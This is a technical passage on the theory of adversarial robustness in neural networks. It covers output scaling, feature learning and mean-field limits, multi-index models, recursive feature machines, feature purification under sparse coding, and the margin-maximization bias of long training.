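Take the two-layer ReLU network from before, with output weights $a_s=\pm1$ and inputs of length one, but divide the sum over neurons by $m^b$ instead of $\sqrt m$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m^{b}}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\max(0,w_s\cdot x).$$

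If the errors are of order one, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves each active neuron by about $\eta/m^b$, and each movement changes the output by about $\eta/m^{2b}$. Because $a_s$ enters each change twice, the sign of $a_s$ cancels and the changes add up to about $\eta\,m^{1-2b}$.

| Output factor | Learning rate | Initial output | Movement of a neuron per step | Change of output per step |
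|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ |
| $1/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt m$ | $1$ | $1$ | $\sqrt m$ |
| $1/m$ | $1$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |
| $1/m$ | $m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ | $1$ |

The first row is the kernel regime. Raising the learning rate there makes the neurons move, but the output explodes. With a factor of $1/m$ and a learning rate of $m$, both the neurons and the output change by order one. A neuron's input $w_s\cdot x$ is also of order one, so a fixed share of the neurons can switch on or off, which changes the feature map. The third row describes the same training slowed down $m$ times.

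The output factor also affects robustness independently of feature learning, because it scales the random slope that makes networks near initialization fragile. At $d=3072$, this slope has a length of about 39 with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, but 0.39 with the factor $1/m$ and 10,000 neurons. The trained part of the output is still of order one. An experiment that compares lazy and rich networks by changing only the output factor therefore changes both the random slope and the features. Starting both networks from paired neurons, as Gao and colleagues did, would remove the random slope from both and leave the difference in features.

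### Infinite-width limits in which features move

With a factor of $1/m$, the output is an average over neurons, and *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) writes it in this form. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so one can track their distribution $\mu_t$ instead of the individual weights:

$$f_t(x) = \int a\,\max(0,w\cdot x)\;d\mu_t(a,w).$$

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) shows that in the mean-field limit, the distribution of a very wide network's neuron weights follows a Wasserstein gradient flow over any bounded training time. The distribution shifts continuously in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, with the size of a shift measured by how far the neurons' weights move. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) restates an earlier theorem that if a two-layer ReLU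 network's initial distribution has a density and training converges, it converges to a global minimum of the training loss.

A global minimum need not be robust, as the classifier $10\,x_2$ in the two-pixel problem shows. The limit could still be useful for studying adversarial training. The output is linear in $\mu$, so for any convex loss the worst-case loss over perturbations is a convex function of $\mu$. The theorem for ordinary training relies on this kind of convexity, but extending it to adversarial training would take more work because the worst perturbation can jump as $\mu$ changes. No such extension appears to have been published.

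For deeper networks, Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, looked for the scaling that lets every layer learn. They start from the usual parametrization, in which one step with a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt m$ makes the output grow like $\sqrt m$. They divide the output by $\sqrt m$ and use a learning rate of order one, which prevents this growth and lets features change. Changing the first layer as well extends feature learning to all layers. They call the result the maximal-update parametrization, or µP. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) gives three conditions for µP: neuron inputs are of order one at initialization, the output is of order one during training, and features change by order one. In the version in *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), the initial variance is 1 for input weights, $1/m$ for hidden weights and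 $1/m^2$ for output weights. Output weights of size $1/m$ affect the initial output in the same way as the factor $1/m$ above.

Putting $1/m$ in front of every layer works less well. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with more than four layers then start at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. µP avoids this, and under µP, learning rates tuned on a narrow network also suit a wider one. Researchers could therefore use µP to test whether robustness changes with width while the amount of feature learning stays the same. There appear to be no robustness results for µP yet.

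Dynamical mean-field theory, which Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) developed in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, tracks kernels instead of weights. They average over the random initial weights of an infinitely wide network. This leaves kernels that are inner products between the hidden activations for two inputs at two moments of training, or between the corresponding gradients passed backwards through the network. These kernels determine how the activations evolve but are themselves computed from the activations, so a solution has to satisfy both relations at once. In principle, it would give the kernel at every moment of training, which Tsilivis and Kempe's formula lacks for rich networks. But no one seems to have computed adversarial perturbations in this way, and solving the equations may take as much work as training a network.

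Researchers also vary the output scale to move a finite network between lazy and rich training. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) does this for deep image networks. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) does it for networks that judge whether two inputs are the same. It uses a richness parameter $\gamma$, with $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ as a stand-in for the kernel regime. The lazy networks needed much more data than the rich ones and were very sensitive to input dimension. Measuring robust accuracy at each setting would be a simple extension if the experiment controlled for the initial slope.

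"Mean field" also names an older theory of signals in random networks. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used it in *Deep Information Propagation* to calculate how deep an untrained network can be before it loses information about the input, and when gradients vanish or explode. Researchers have applied this theory to adversarial training, but this kind of mean-field analysis does not track learned features.

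### Targets that depend on a few directions

Another way to make moving features tractable is to restrict the data, as sparse-coding and margin-based analyses also do. In a multi-index model, the target depends on the input only through $k$ directions:

$$\mathbb E[y\mid x] = g(Ux),$$

where $U$ has $k$ orthonormal rows and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Learning features here means turning the hidden weights towards these directions, after which the network only has to fit a function of $k$ variables.

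A single gradient step can be enough. Suppose that $y = (u\cdot x)^2 - 1$ for one direction $u$, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the hidden weights have length one and come in pairs, so that the initial output is zero. The first step moves neuron $s$ in the direction $a_s\,\mathbb E[\,y\,\mathbf 1(w_s\cdot x>0)\,x\,]$. For Gaussian inputs, the indicator expands into $\tfrac12 + (w_s\cdot x)/\sqrt{2\pi}$ plus higher-order terms. The constant contributes nothing, because $\mathbb E[yx]=0$, and the linear term gives

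$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\mathbb E\big[y\,xx^\top\big]\,w_s = \frac{2\,(u\cdot w_s)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;u .$$

The rest is much smaller in high dimension, so every neuron moves along $u$ or $-u$. If the step is long enough to outweigh the initial weights, all the neurons end up pointing in one of these two directions.

At the start, $u\cdot w_s$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging over $n$ samples leaves random noise of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the signal stands out only if $n$ is well above $d^2$. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2024) uses an algorithm by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi with a matching sample count. For polynomials of one direction, another algorithm needs only about $d$ samples because it takes two gradient steps on each sample. Some other targets need a higher power of $d$.

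### The best directions for robust learning

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues asked which directions a robust predictor should use. They measure robustness by the adversarial risk

$$\mathrm{AR}(f) = \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

and assume that the label and the relevant coordinates $Ux$ are jointly independent of all the other coordinates. Their first theorem says that for any predictor $f$, the averaged predictor $h(Ux) = \mathbb E[f(x)\mid Ux]$ has an adversarial risk at least as low. The directions that are best for ordinary learning are therefore also sufficient for the best robust predictor.

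In the proof, an attacker gains nothing against $h$ by changing irrelevant coordinates, so one can assume that the perturbation lies in the relevant subspace. The attacker can use the same perturbation against $f$. With the relevant coordinates and the label fixed, $f$ still varies with the irrelevant coordinates, and this variation can only add to its average squared error. So the average squared error of $f$ under attack is at least as large as that of $h$.

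Although the directions stay the same, the function of them changes. For $y=u\cdot x$ with standard Gaussian inputs and $\epsilon=1$, the predictor $c\,(u\cdot x)$ has an adversarial risk of about

$$1 - 0.404\,c\,(1-c).$$

The exact predictor, $c=1$, does no better under attack than always predicting zero. The best choice is $c=\tfrac12$, with a risk of about 0.90. Reweighting a feature that ordinary training has found is enough to achieve this risk.

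At $d=3072$, $\epsilon=1$ is about 1.8% of the typical input length, the same relative size as the step that fools a random network. But in this model the attacker changes the one quantity that determines the answer, so the remaining error is a different kind of vulnerability from that of a classifier that relies on pixel patterns people ignore.

### Is robust learning as easy as standard learning?

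Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-phase method. The first phase trains the hidden weights on clean data to find $U$. The second freezes them and uses adversarial training on the output weights alone. They prove that the number of samples needed in the second phase does not depend on $d$, and conclude that robust learning is "just as easy as standard learning".

This is true of how the sample count scales with $d$ when the attack budget is constant, but their own bounds do not support the claim that the total number of extra samples is independent of $d$. To get within $\kappa$ of the best adversarial risk $\mathrm{AR}^*$ for polynomials of one direction, their method needs about

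$$\frac{d}{\tilde\kappa^2}\ \text{samples},\qquad \tilde\kappa = \min\!\Big(\kappa,\ \frac{\kappa^2}{\mathrm{AR}^*}\Big).$$

Without an attack or label noise, $\mathrm{AR}^*=0$ and the bound is $d/\kappa^2$. Under attack, $\mathrm{AR}^*$ is about 0.9 in the example above, and the bound rises to roughly $d/\kappa^4$. For $\kappa=0.1$, this raises the number of samples from $100\,d$ to about $8{,}000\,d$, up to constants and logarithms. The extra samples are used in the first phase, because robust learning needs a more accurate estimate of the directions. These are upper bounds, so a better proof might remove the difference.

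The second phase can also require many samples. If the unspecified constants are one, the bound at $\kappa=0.1$ exceeds $10^{21}$ samples for general functions of a single direction, but is only about 100 for low-degree polynomials. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues say that the dependence on $\kappa$ can probably be improved. They also assume that the adversarial training problem for the output weights can be solved exactly, and leave the computation to future work.

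Both main assumptions are necessary. The best robust predictor generally uses a different direction if the relevant coordinate is correlated with others, or if the attacks are $\ell_\infty$. For example, under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a small budget $\epsilon$, the best linear predictor of $y=u\cdot x$ has weights $u - c\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$ for some $c>0$, which points along $u$ only in special cases. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and most attacks on images use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the theorem does not cover the image experiments of Loo and colleagues. But it does prove that their method of adversarially training a linear layer on ordinary features can work.

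In simulations with $d=100$, 100 neurons and $\epsilon=1$, adversarial training of all layers from a random start did considerably worse than first training on clean data, even though every step used new samples. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave open what adversarial training learns in the first layer.

They also tried a clean first phase with a convolutional network on handwritten digits, but then trained all its layers adversarially. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, robust accuracy was 87.2% after ten clean and ten adversarial epochs, compared with 82% after eleven adversarial epochs. At 0.4, it was 75.3% compared with 69%. These runs were short, so the clean phase may only have sped up training. In the longer runs of Li and colleagues and of *Ignition Phase*, a clean first phase saved time but did not raise robust accuracy for standard adversarial training.

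Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2024) take a less favourable view of ordinary training in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. On three image datasets, they found that it learned mainly non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened robust ones. They made images that match the hidden representation of a standard or an adversarially trained network, then tracked a new network's accuracy on them. This method partly favours the result they found, because the "non-robust" images come from a network trained in the standard way. The two papers are compatible if ordinary training finds both kinds of feature but puts most weight on the non-robust ones. If it failed to find the robust ones at all, adversarial training of the last layer could not add them.

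### Kernel machines that learn features

Features can also change in a model that has no hidden weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that repeatedly adjusts how much each direction of the input counts. Starting from an ordinary kernel $K$, such as a Gaussian one, it uses

$$K_M(x,z) = K\big(\sqrt M\,x,\ \sqrt M\,z\big),$$

where $M$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that starts as the identity. Each round fits a kernel regression $f_M$ and then replaces $M$ by the average gradient outer product of the fitted function:

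$$M \leftarrow \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_x f_M(x_i)\,\nabla_x f_M(x_i)^\top .$$

The feature map is fixed within each round, and a formula gives the solution. The map then changes between rounds in a way that depends on the labels. A kernel method can therefore learn features, so the important distinction is between fixed and changing kernels.

If the fitted function has the form $g(Ux)$, its gradients are combinations of the rows of $U$. The new $M$ then gives all other directions zero weight, so an attacker can no longer use them. This should help when the first kernel regression has picked up random slopes in irrelevant directions.

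However, the gradients in $M$ are also the ones an attacker follows, so the update strengthens whatever directions the current model is most sensitive to. In the two-pixel problem, an exact fit with a linear kernel gives $f(x)=10\,x_2$. The update is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix},$$

and the new kernel, $100\,x_2z_2$, no longer contains the robust first pixel. Reweighting could have made the classifier robust before the update, but no choice of weights can do so afterwards, and clean prediction is no better.

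Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared recursive feature machines, run for up to five rounds, with the corresponding fixed kernels and with neural networks. On two datasets of handwritten characters, KMNIST and QMNIST, the fixed kernels were more robust at all attack sizes and in both norms. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the two were about equally robust. Fixed kernels were often more robust when the extra rounds had improved clean accuracy, and for one kernel, robustness fell as the number of rounds grew. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, however, feature learning raised the accuracy of a Gaussian kernel by 20 percentage points and produced the most robust model in the comparison.

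These tests do not isolate the effect of feature learning. Yadav and colleagues tuned each model, including the kernel's length scale (the distance over which it treats inputs as similar), for clean accuracy. They found that a shorter length scale increases robustness. Replacing $M$ also rescales all distances, so a recursive feature machine may differ from its fixed kernel in effective length scale as well as in features.

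Both kinds of kernel machine were usually more robust than fully connected networks trained on clean images. This does not contradict Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that regression with tangent kernels can be fragile, because the kernels here are Gaussian and Laplacian. One fixed Gaussian kernel, trained with a logistic loss, kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST under changes of 40/255 per pixel. An adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%, but it had been trained on changes of only 16/255.

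The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to classify. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most 4 points on four of five pairs of classes, and a small convolutional network was more robust than the kernel machines to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The attacks were PGD and only one component of AutoAttack. An additional attack that does not use the model's gradients gave no sign that PGD had failed just because the kernel machines' gradients were unhelpful, though Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernels.

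## Fragility from neurons that mix features, and the limit proved for fixed kernels

Yadav and colleagues compared particular kernel machines on particular datasets, so their experiments cannot show whether other weights on the same fixed features would have been more robust. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved for one model of data that ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile two-layer network and that adversarial training makes it robust. They also proved, under very restrictive conditions, that no choice of weights on the network's random initial tangent features gives a robust classifier.

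### Sparse inputs and a thresholded score

The model, known as sparse coding, builds each input from a few patterns out of a large dictionary:

$$x = Mz + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(w^*\cdot z).$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the orthogonal matrix $M$ are the patterns, the hidden vector $z$ contains the amount of each pattern in the input, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, with $k$ below $\sqrt d$. These entries are independent, have random signs and lie between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1 in absolute value. The weights $w^*$ are all of order one, so every pattern matters about equally for the label.

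In a simplified case, each pattern is a single coordinate, there is no noise, $d = 10{,}000$, and 100 coordinates are active, each with a value of $\pm0.1$. The weights are $\pm1$. The score $w^*\cdot x$ is then a sum of 100 terms of size 0.1 with random signs, so its typical size is 1. An attacker who moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the score changes it by $10{,}000\,\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = 0.0001$ is enough to bring a score of that size to zero.

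Now ignore every coordinate smaller than 0.05:

$$\sum_{j} w^*_j\,x_j\,\mathbf 1(|x_j|\ge 0.05).$$

On clean inputs this score is the same as before. But a small perturbation no longer has any effect through the 9,900 inactive coordinates, so the attacker has to use the 100 active ones and needs $\epsilon$ of about 0.01. The second score is a hundred times more robust. (Rounding each coordinate to $-0.1$, 0 or 0.1 would do even better, but only because this simplified case has a single active size. The full model allows many.)

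Two ReLU neurons can apply such a threshold, since $\max(0,x_j-b)-\max(0,-x_j-b)$ is zero whenever $|x_j|\le b$. A two-layer network can therefore represent a robust classifier for this task, but clean training does not produce it.

### How clean training mixes the patterns

Allen-Zhu and Li study the network

$$f(x)=\sum_{s=1}^m\big[\max(0,w_s\cdot x-b)-\max(0,-w_s\cdot x-b)\big]$$

with $m=d^{1+c_0}$ for a small constant $c_0$, so slightly more neurons than patterns. Gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, which start out random and very small. The output weights stay fixed, the threshold $b$ rises on a preset schedule, and a penalty discourages large weights. They also add a little noise inside each ReLU to smooth it.

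At the start, every neuron has a small random component along every pattern. In some neurons, one component happens to be slightly larger than usual, and it grows faster than the rest until the neuron points mainly along that pattern. Every pattern gets at least one such neuron. Accuracy is still around 50% at this stage, but the network has already left the kernel regime, because which neurons are active on which inputs now bears little relation to the initial state.

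Then the loss falls, and each neuron keeps its main pattern but also picks up a little of all the others. Up to scale and sign, a neuron tuned to pattern $j$ ends up close to

$$w_s \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right)\sum_{j'\ne j} w^*_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

The sum is the "dense mixture". A rough calculation explains its size. The neuron learns only from inputs on which it is active, which are those that contain pattern $j$, so it picks up the whole correlation between $j$ and the label. Another pattern $j'$ is about equally correlated with the label but appears in only a fraction $k/d$ of these inputs. The pull towards $j'$ is therefore $k/d$ times as strong as the pull towards $j$, or 1% as strong in the example.

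These small pulls all point along $Mw^*$, because $y\,(w^*\cdot z)$ is never negative. Gradient descent follows this correlation even when the noise is so strong that $Mw^*$ would be useless as a classifier by itself. Starting with pure patterns does not prevent this, because further clean training adds the mixture to them.

### Why the mixture matters only under attack

In the example, the mixture adds about $0.01\times 1=0.01$ to a neuron's input on clean data. The main pattern contributes 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05, so the mixture rarely changes whether the neuron is active. The mixture also pushes the output towards the correct label, so lowering the loss on clean data doesn't require removing it.

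An attacker who moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ against $w^*$ shifts the main pattern's contribution by only $\epsilon$, but the mixture's by $0.01\times10{,}000\,\epsilon=100\,\epsilon$. With about 100 neurons active, the output moves by roughly $10{,}000\,\epsilon$. In general, $k$ active neurons each shift by about $k\epsilon$, so the output moves by about $k^2\epsilon$. The table below gives the approximate change per coordinate that flips each kind of score in the simplified case, with all constants set to one.

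| Score | General size | 100 active, value ±0.1 | 25 active, value ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $1/d$ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Thresholded, mixed neurons | $1/k^2$ | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| Thresholded, pure neurons | $1/k$ | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The case with 25 active coordinates is closer to the theorems than the case with 100. With 100, the mixture is as long as the main pattern, although each of its components is tiny. With 25, it is only a quarter as long, and the cosine between a mixed neuron and a pure one is about 0.97. In that case, removing the mixture changes the neuron's direction only slightly but makes the classifier 25 times as robust.

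### What the theorems prove

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Allen-Zhu and Li assume that the absolute entries in each row and each column of $M$ add up to less than any fixed power of $d$. This excludes patterns that spread over an entire image, such as sine waves. With $c_1$ another small constant, they state two results:

- After clean training, the network is accurate on nearly all clean inputs but fails on nearly all inputs under perturbations of size $1/k^{2-c_1}$ per coordinate.
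- After subsequent adversarial training, it classifies nearly all inputs correctly under every perturbation of up to $1/k^{1.75+2c_0}$ per coordinate.

The first result agrees with the estimate of $1/k^2$. It holds even with unlimited training data and very long training, so overfitting is not the cause. The perturbation that fools the network points along $-y\,Mw^*$, which depends only on the data, so it also fools other networks trained on the same task. The second radius is about $k^{0.25}$ times the first, but still well below the $1/k$ radius for pure neurons. A similar gap provably holds for $\ell_2$ attacks.

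The $\ell_\infty$ theorem in the main text allows $k$ to be a very small power of $d$, but the detailed proof that clean training fails needs $k$ above roughly $d^{1/3}$. The explicit corollary gives a gap for $k$ between $d^{0.3334}$ and $d^{0.3999}$, which is 22 to 40 active patterns when $d=10{,}000$. If all constants were one, the two radii would then differ by a factor of only 2.2 to 2.5. Under the same assumption, a tenfold difference would require 10,000 active patterns and at least $10^{10}$ coordinates.

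### How adversarial training removes the mixture

The adversarial phase starts from the clean-trained network. The attack changes every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the label, which pulls each active neuron away from the mixture. On clean inputs, the pull towards any one pattern in the mixture averages about $1/d$, because a score of about 1 is spread over $d$ patterns. When $\epsilon$ exceeds $1/d$, the attack's pull is stronger and the mixture shrinks. The pull towards the neuron's main pattern is larger, about $1/k$, because that pattern is one of only $k$ present whenever the neuron is active. The main pattern therefore remains as long as $\epsilon$ is below $1/k$. In the example with 100 active coordinates, adversarial training can remove the mixture and keep the main pattern when $\epsilon$ is between 0.0001 and 0.01.

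This estimate ignores how the attack changes as the mixture shrinks. The proof avoids the problem by approximating the network at each training step with a model that is linear in the weight changes. Allen-Zhu and Li show that without the mixtures, this linear model would have almost the same loss on attacked inputs as the clean-trained network has on clean ones. Gradient descent then does nearly as well as the mixture-free model, on average over the training steps. The argument works for any attack method, but it guarantees robustness only to the method used in training. If that method is a single gradient step scaled to the budget, the guarantee extends to every perturbation within the budget, because the network is nearly linear over that distance and one step finds nearly the worst perturbation.

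The total squared change in the weights during adversarial training is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process feature purification, since it cleans up the features that clean training found without discovering new ones or discarding old ones.

At the radius in the theorem, the attack shifts a neuron's input by less than the threshold, so the same neurons mostly stay active and subtracting the mixtures is a linear correction to the weights. This suggests, though they do not claim it, that the tangent features of the clean-trained network may already be enough for a robust classifier. That would fit the 76.15% robust accuracy that Loo and colleagues obtained by adversarially training on a frozen kernel from normal training, if that figure holds under stronger attacks. The correction here is to the hidden weights, with the output weights fixed, whereas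 Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues needed to change only the output weights in their model.

### The limit for a random tangent kernel

For the kernel, Allen-Zhu and Li take the easiest version of the task. The patterns are single coordinates and there is no noise, so a linear function separates the classes perfectly. A predictor in the kernel regime has the form

$$p(x)=\sum_{s=1}^m (v_s\cdot x)\big[\Pr(w_s\cdot x+\rho_s\ge b_s)-\Pr(-w_s\cdot x+\rho_s\ge b_s)\big].$$

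The hidden weights $w_s$ are standard normal and stay fixed, the $\rho_s$ are the smoothing noise, and training may choose the vectors $v_s$ freely.

Suppose that $m\le d^C$ for some constant $C>1$. Then there is a constant $c>0$, depending on $C$, such that for large $d$ and any $k$ between $d^{c/100}$ and $d^{0.5-c/100}$, with high probability over the hidden weights, every such predictor has a robust error of at least

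$$\frac{1-o(1)}2\quad\text{for changes of up to } \tau=d^{-c}\text{ per coordinate.}$$

A classifier that always outputs $+1$ also has a robust error of one half, so no method of training the $v_s$ can do meaningfully better at this radius. A corollary extends the bound to every polynomial of constant degree.

At the smallest permitted $k$, the radius $\tau$ equals $1/k^{100}$. Adversarial training of the full network withstands about $1/k^{1.76}$, which is much larger.

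The proof closely approximates the kernel predictor with a polynomial of constant degree. This is possible because the attacker first adds a little random noise to the input, which smooths the points where neurons switch on or off, and because the random hidden weights spread over all coordinates. Thousands of small changes to the input can add up in such a polynomial, whereas the thresholded score removes them. A single perturbation $\delta$ within budget therefore gives the polynomial a large value, and adding a typical sparse input $x$ changes that value only slightly. As a result, the predictor gives $x+\delta$ and $-x+\delta$ the same sign. Since $x$ and $-x$ have opposite labels, it gets at least one of them wrong.

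The linear score in the example fails in the same way. Adding $\delta=0.001\,w^*$ to an input raises the score by 10, while a typical input contributes only $+1$ or $-1$, so the perturbed score is positive for both $x$ and $-x$. The same $\delta$ changes the thresholded score by at most about 0.1.

### How much the bound shows about feature learning

The theorem shows that, in this data model, robustness at the stated radius requires features better than the random initial ones. It does not show that vulnerability depends on learned features, because both the fixed-kernel predictor and the clean-trained network, whose features have changed completely, are fragile.

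However, better features don't have to be learned. Someone who knew the patterns could fix the functions $x_j\,\mathbf 1(|x_j|\ge0.05)$ in advance and fit a robust classifier by choosing only their weights. The random features fail because they are unrelated to the patterns. In other tasks, a fixed architecture might build in some of the relevant structure. The theorem covers fully connected networks with random hidden weights, so it does not apply to every kernel one could choose before training.

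It also does not cover the infinite-width limit, because the width must be at most a fixed power of $d$, and $c$ must shrink in the proof as that power grows. It therefore does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who assume a universal kernel and allow a radius in weight space that can be exponential in $d$.

The constants are a more serious limitation. The proof requires $c$ to be at most $1/(100{,}000\,(C+1))$, which is less than five millionths. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the kernel fails at radius $d^{-c}$ and that the adversarially trained network is robust at a radius of about $k^{-1.75}$. The network's radius is larger only if $k$ is below $d^{c/1.75}$, so even an input with two active patterns would need more than $10^{100{,}000}$ coordinates. They did not try to optimise these constants, and the network's advantage may well appear at ordinary sizes, but the theorem does not establish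 that.

The proofs of the two gaps therefore apply at different levels of sparsity. The proof that clean training fails requires $k$ above roughly $d^{1/3}$. For such $k$, the kernel provably fails only at a radius far larger than the radius at which the adversarially trained network is provably robust, so the bound does not show that the network is more robust than the kernel. The abstract presents all the results as holding at the same radius, but the detailed conditions do not support this.

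### Does the explanation carry over to images?

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the fragility to the combination of gradient descent and sparse data. They note that clean training already gives the best robust accuracy for well-conditioned mixtures of Gaussian clusters with linear labels. Their argument also assumes that patterns occur independently and matter about equally for the label, and natural images may have neither property.

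They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNets and AlexNet, an older convolutional network. A clean-trained ResNet-34 had 93.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under PGD with changes of 4/255 per pixel. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 61.4% from random weights and to 61.9% from clean-trained weights. Starting from clean-trained weights, as the theorem assumes, therefore did not reduce robust accuracy.

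To look for purification in deep layers, they first trained the ResNet-34 adversarially, then froze the layers below a chosen one and gave the chosen layer and those above it new random weights. They trained these upper layers on clean images, and then adversarially. As predicted, clean training turned the chosen layer's neurons far from their random start, and adversarial training turned them much less. The second change was small partly because they stopped adversarial training once accuracy matched that of the original robust network, since neurons can drift too far or even swap places in longer training.

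After the clean phase, robust accuracy was 0% even though the frozen lower layers came from a robust network. Loo and colleagues got 55.46% when clean training could only learn new weights on the frozen kernel of an adversarially trained network. The attacks and architectures differ, but the results are consistent with the idea that clean training adds fragile components wherever it can change features.

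The evidence for sparsity is also encouraging but indirect. Allen-Zhu and Li could reconstruct images from about 4% or fewer of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet. Perturbations that fool clean-trained networks needed denser combinations of features than those that fool adversarially trained ones, as the theory predicts. The clearer images that Loo and colleagues obtained from the kernel eigenvectors of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 also fit the theory. None of these tests measures whether a dense mixture causes a practical network's errors.

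### Later models with robust and non-robust features

The theorem assumes that adversarial training starts from a network already trained on clean data, but in practice it usually starts from random weights. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* covers that case for a different model of data. Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li divide each input into patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and many contain a weak, non-robust one. The attacker can change the input enough to replace the weak feature with that of another class, but not enough to replace the strong one. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly the non-robust features in standard training and the robust ones in adversarial training.

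The simulation used one patch with a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches with a non-robust feature of strength 1. Its ReLU is smoothed near zero, where it rises like a cube. Early in training, each feature's weight therefore grows in proportion to the weight squared times the sum of the feature's cubed strengths, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. If both weights start equal, the robust one has only about doubled when the non-robust one starts growing rapidly. The loss then becomes small, and learning slows before the robust feature can catch up.

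In adversarial training, the attacker could change each coordinate by 1.2. This erases the weak feature once the network relies on it, so that feature's weight stops growing. The strong feature keeps a strength of at least 0.8, and its weight continues to grow. The simulated network had perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy for about 150 epochs, and then its robust accuracy began to rise.

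In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, every pattern is robust, and training creates the fragile part by mixing patterns. In the patch model, by contrast, the data contain non-robust features from the start, and the theorem explains why training leads the network to rely on them. The patch model analysis also includes no lower bound for fixed kernels, so it shows that changing features can produce robustness, but not that a fixed feature map would fail.

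Adversarial training does not always produce clean features. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) analyses a convolutional network trained on patches of signal and noise, and proves that the network comes to fit the noise in individual training examples substantially. This is a possible mechanism for robust overfitting. The purification theorem avoids this case by assuming a large enough training set.

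*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) derives exact dynamics for adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) trains a toy model on artificial data in which the non-robust features are known. Adversarial training dropped exactly those features at every sparsity level tested, including two where standard training kept every feature. This result has no proof, but it is closer to the patch model's prediction than to purification, in which adversarial training keeps every feature and cleans it.

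## Fragility from neurons that average features

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, each neuron learns one pattern of its own plus a small amount of all the others. If the data form well-separated clusters instead, the features can mix so much that every neuron points along the average of a whole class. Such a network classifies clean inputs correctly but misclassifies them after small perturbations, even though robust networks exist for the same data. The proofs use the implicit bias of long training towards small weights.

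### What long training converges to

The logistic loss on a sample, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, never reaches zero. Once a network classifies all its training samples correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction converges.

Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, characterised this direction for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by $c>0$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. The two-layer ReLU network

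$$f(x)=\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\max(0,\,w_s\cdot x+b_s)$$

is homogeneous with power 2 if both layers train. (Hidden biases $b_s$ do not break this, but an output bias would.) Suppose that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, reaches a loss low enough that every training sample is on the correct side. Then the direction of the weights $\theta$ converges to that of a stationary point of

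$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a margin-maximization problem. It asks for the smallest weights that give every sample an output of at least 1 on the correct side. At a stationary point, there are multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),\qquad \lambda_i\big(y_i f(x_i;\theta)-1\big)=0 .$$

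The second condition sets $\lambda_i$ to zero for every sample whose output exceeds the required 1. In the first, the gradient with respect to $w_s$ is $a_s x_i$ if neuron $s$ is active on $x_i$ and zero if it is not, so

$$w_s=a_s\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma_{is}\,x_i ,$$

where $\sigma_{is}$ is 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one and something in between at the switching point. Each neuron's weights are therefore a weighted sum of training samples. Samples whose label matches the sign of $a_s$ enter with a plus sign, the others with a minus sign.

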